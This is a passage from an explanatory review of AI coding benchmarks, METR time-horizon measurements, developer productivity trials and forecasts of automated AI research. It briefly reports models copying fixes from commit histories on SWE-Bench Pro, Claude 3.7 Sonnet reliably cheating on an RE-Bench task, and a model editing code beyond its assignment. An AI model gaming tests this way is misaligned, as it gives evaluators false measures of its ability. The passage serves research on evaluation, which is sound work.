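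The training data of all three models clearly included some of the answers, but it is much harder to tell how many points this added to their scores. GPT-5 had access to the solution when it wrote its questions, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure the questions hadn't given too much away. Even so, a model that reproduces a fix when prompted this way won't necessarily use it when working on the bug. Newer models have also improved on problems that are unlikely to be in their training data. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.8%, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of the progress.

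### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks that often require changes to several files. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The new benchmark remained useful for only a few months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure is Claude Mythos 5's score in a table R&D World (2026) published in June. The scaffold also affected scores on this benchmark. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with only a command line and 54.7% in the Codex agent, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

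When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

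A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. A task also counted as broken if its tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which would explain some of those passes. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

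Faults of this kind both raise and lower scores, so a reader can't simply correct for them. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Did progress speed up?

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure the pace of progress, especially once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead used four broader measures:

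- the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well each predicted the next six months. A single straight line from 2023 onward predicted poorly on the first three measures. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data support a speed-up but not an exact rate.

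WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

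### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a sound test suite checks only whether code works. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, since they will have to look after it for years. In March 2026 METR published a study of how much difference these additional criteria make.

METR paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and were not told who or what had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes.

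The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On that scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than they did on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were only untidy, but others didn't fix the bug or broke other parts of the code.

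The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That is surprisingly few given OpenAI's audit. The models of 2024 and 2025 may have failed mostly because their patches were wrong. The sample also left out Django, SymPy and Pylint.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have helped. Anthropic later saw this on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Devin's maker Cognition that grades whether a patch is fit to merge. At its higher effort settings, Claude Opus 5 lost points for improving code it hadn't been asked to touch. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of those points.

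Newer models still have trouble with this kind of grading. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October 2026 on Cognition's harder *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), at 45.5%. In another test, SWE-CoWork, agents joined a simulated software company where the requirements were scattered among 26 colleagues. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

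### Trials with programmers

None of these benchmarks measures whether a programmer gets more done with the tool than without it. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign which programmers use it, or which tasks they use it on.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported a randomized trial of Copilot in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They recruited 95 professional programmers through Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. A random 45 of them got Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a wide confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft, which sell Copilot. The task suited the tool, because public code contains many small web servers and the programmers didn't have to understand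 an existing project.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

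The confidence interval for that slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just ruled out no effect. It gives stronger evidence that developers can badly misjudge how much AI is helping them. The developers were plausibly slower because they already knew their projects extremely well and spent time writing prompts and checking code, much of which they then rejected. METR thinks the maintainers' verdicts make the result slightly less surprising, since a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work.

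METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no change.

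METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

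METR believes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in its first trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", a somewhat stronger claim than the confidence intervals support. The 19% slowdown remains a fair result for the tools and developers of early 2025, but is no longer a good guide to how current agents affect programmers' speed.

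METR is now considering other designs, such as assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but the developers who rely on AI most would be even less likely to sign up.

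## What coding progress meant for forecasts of automated AI research

Much of AI research is software work. Researchers write training code, run experiments, fix whatever breaks and analyse the results. An AI that codes well could therefore help researchers build the next AI faster, and that AI would code even better.

The argument that coding progress will lead to automated AI research has weaknesses. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does it instantly, the researcher gets at most twice as much done, because the other half takes as long as before. Experiments also need large numbers of expensive chips, and faster coding doesn't produce more of them. Somebody has to judge which experiments are worth running. It can also take months to find out whether a research idea works, which makes research a poor fit for reinforcement learning.

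Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guessed in *Timelines Forecast* that AI which made researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress (the discovery of better training methods) by only 15%, because computing power is limited. Jurkovic also assumed that algorithms account for half of all AI progress, so overall progress would be only about 7% faster. A much larger speedup would require AI that does nearly all the work, and forecasts of when that will happen have relied heavily on one measure of coding ability.

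### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100, a time horizon can keep growing as long as longer tasks are available for testing.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks for METR. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. It had only estimates for 21 tasks.

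Each model then tried every task about eight times. From the results, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for that model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. With a fivefold gap, a model with a one-hour horizon has about an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

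In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

A one-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take a capable person who is new to the project. It doesn't mean that a model can work alone for an hour. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. A one-hour task on this scale might therefore take a maintainer between three and twelve minutes. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, but improved on them about as fast as on other tasks.

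### From one hour to 27

By November 2026, 20 months after METR's first result, a one-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would have grown to 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have given 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours. They measured up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks, which taken at face value is a doubling every 4.2 months.

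The seven-month trend was clearly too slow, but it is hard to say by how much because METR changed the tasks. It had to do so because it had too few long ones. From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If these are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, models will get shorter horizons on the new set even if they are no less capable.

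The old task set also had problems with its long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and changing the mix of tasks shifted the trend somewhat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

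The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Individual results have misled people. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. After November's result of 27 hours, the original guess looks rather good.

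### AI 2027's superhuman coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the best-known forecast built on this trend. It describes AI companies automating first coding and then AI research itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they also gave weight to a long range of later dates.

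The turning point in the scenario is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

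Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. One was to extend METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. They started from 15 minutes, the length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time, and assumed this would double every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the task length a superhuman coder would need to reach was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

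The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling is faster than the last. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take ten working years requires about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take 73 months, until 2031. If each took 10% less time than the one before, they would take 37 months, until 2028. The median in Lifland's simulation was earlier still, 2027, at least partly because the simulation also included AI speeding up research along the way.

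The other method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a piece of training code run faster. Each task is scored on a continuous scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two tasks, one because models could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts. A curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

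A model at that level could still be a long way from doing an engineer's job, because RE-Bench tasks are small and come with a score to aim at. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own forecasts, and two of them estimated the gaps:

| Gap after RE-Bench (median, months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
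|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or scores | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch's overall median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Its forecasters expected models to manage month-long tasks sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. But they allowed more time for models to overcome nearly every difference between benchmarks and real work, including three times as long as Lifland for learning to work without supplied feedback.

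### Criticism and revisions

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings takes 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, almost regardless of its starting length. Starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the ten-year horizon by only about four months. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly when extended backwards, and that there was too little evidence to support such an elaborate model.

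Lifland accepted some of the corrections but defended the attempt. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecasters conceded that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment and said there isn't enough evidence to do without it. They also reported a bug in how the simulation calculated the speed-up in research from AI. In their example, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Mistakes of this kind had made the median forecast about nine months too early.

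titotal was right about the curve. The critique doesn't rule out faster growth, though, and doubling times have in fact shortened since then. Lifland and Jurkovic's reason for expecting this was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step, at least for people, than going from one day to two.

*AI 2027* predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. That August, the commenter Aaron Staley pointed out in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that the best score was about 75%. No model passed 85% until the following April. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked all the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to 75% in July.

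In December 2025, the group had replaced its model and changed the milestone from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Unlike the superhuman coder, it has no fixed requirement for speed or cost. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was late 2029, but by April 2026 it had moved to mid-2028, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Time horizons had kept growing fast, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

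Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were also losing confidence in time horizons. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up engineers at the AI companies and extend that trend.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites programs with Gemini models and picks the best versions with automatic tests. The company reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules had recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

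By late 2026, METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

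The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that share because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

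Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but it says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

METR's assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. It is a much higher bar than either of the coding milestones, so the group's dates don't form a single series:

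| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched that speedup, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

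Filtering a model this way works if the world has taken an unlikely path that the model describes correctly. It works less well if the model is wrong, as its authors say it was. The forecast is also sensitive to METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, and would be no reason to move any forecast dates earlier.

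Google DeepMind's evidence was less striking. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have meant something broader than the October report measured. Until Google DeepMind publishes figures for his claim, the report is the better evidence.

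OpenAI looked at tasks its staff had handed to AI. On those that would take a person two to four hours, its models succeeded without help 46% of the time. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours at 50% success, far below METR's figure of 27 hours.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long.

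Part of the 33-fold gap may come from whose hours are counted. If OpenAI's times are for its own staff, who know the code, they should be much shorter than METR's times for the same work. Applying the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found would shrink the gap to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Whose hours are counted can't explain the slower growth, because it would affect the June and October figures alike. As the models improved, staff may have given them harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon.

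METR's November tests also included two kinds of task that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. This is a small sample, but designing a useful evaluation is a fair example of AI researchers' work. An AI that fails at it could hardly count as a superhuman AI researcher, even if it counts as a superhuman coder.
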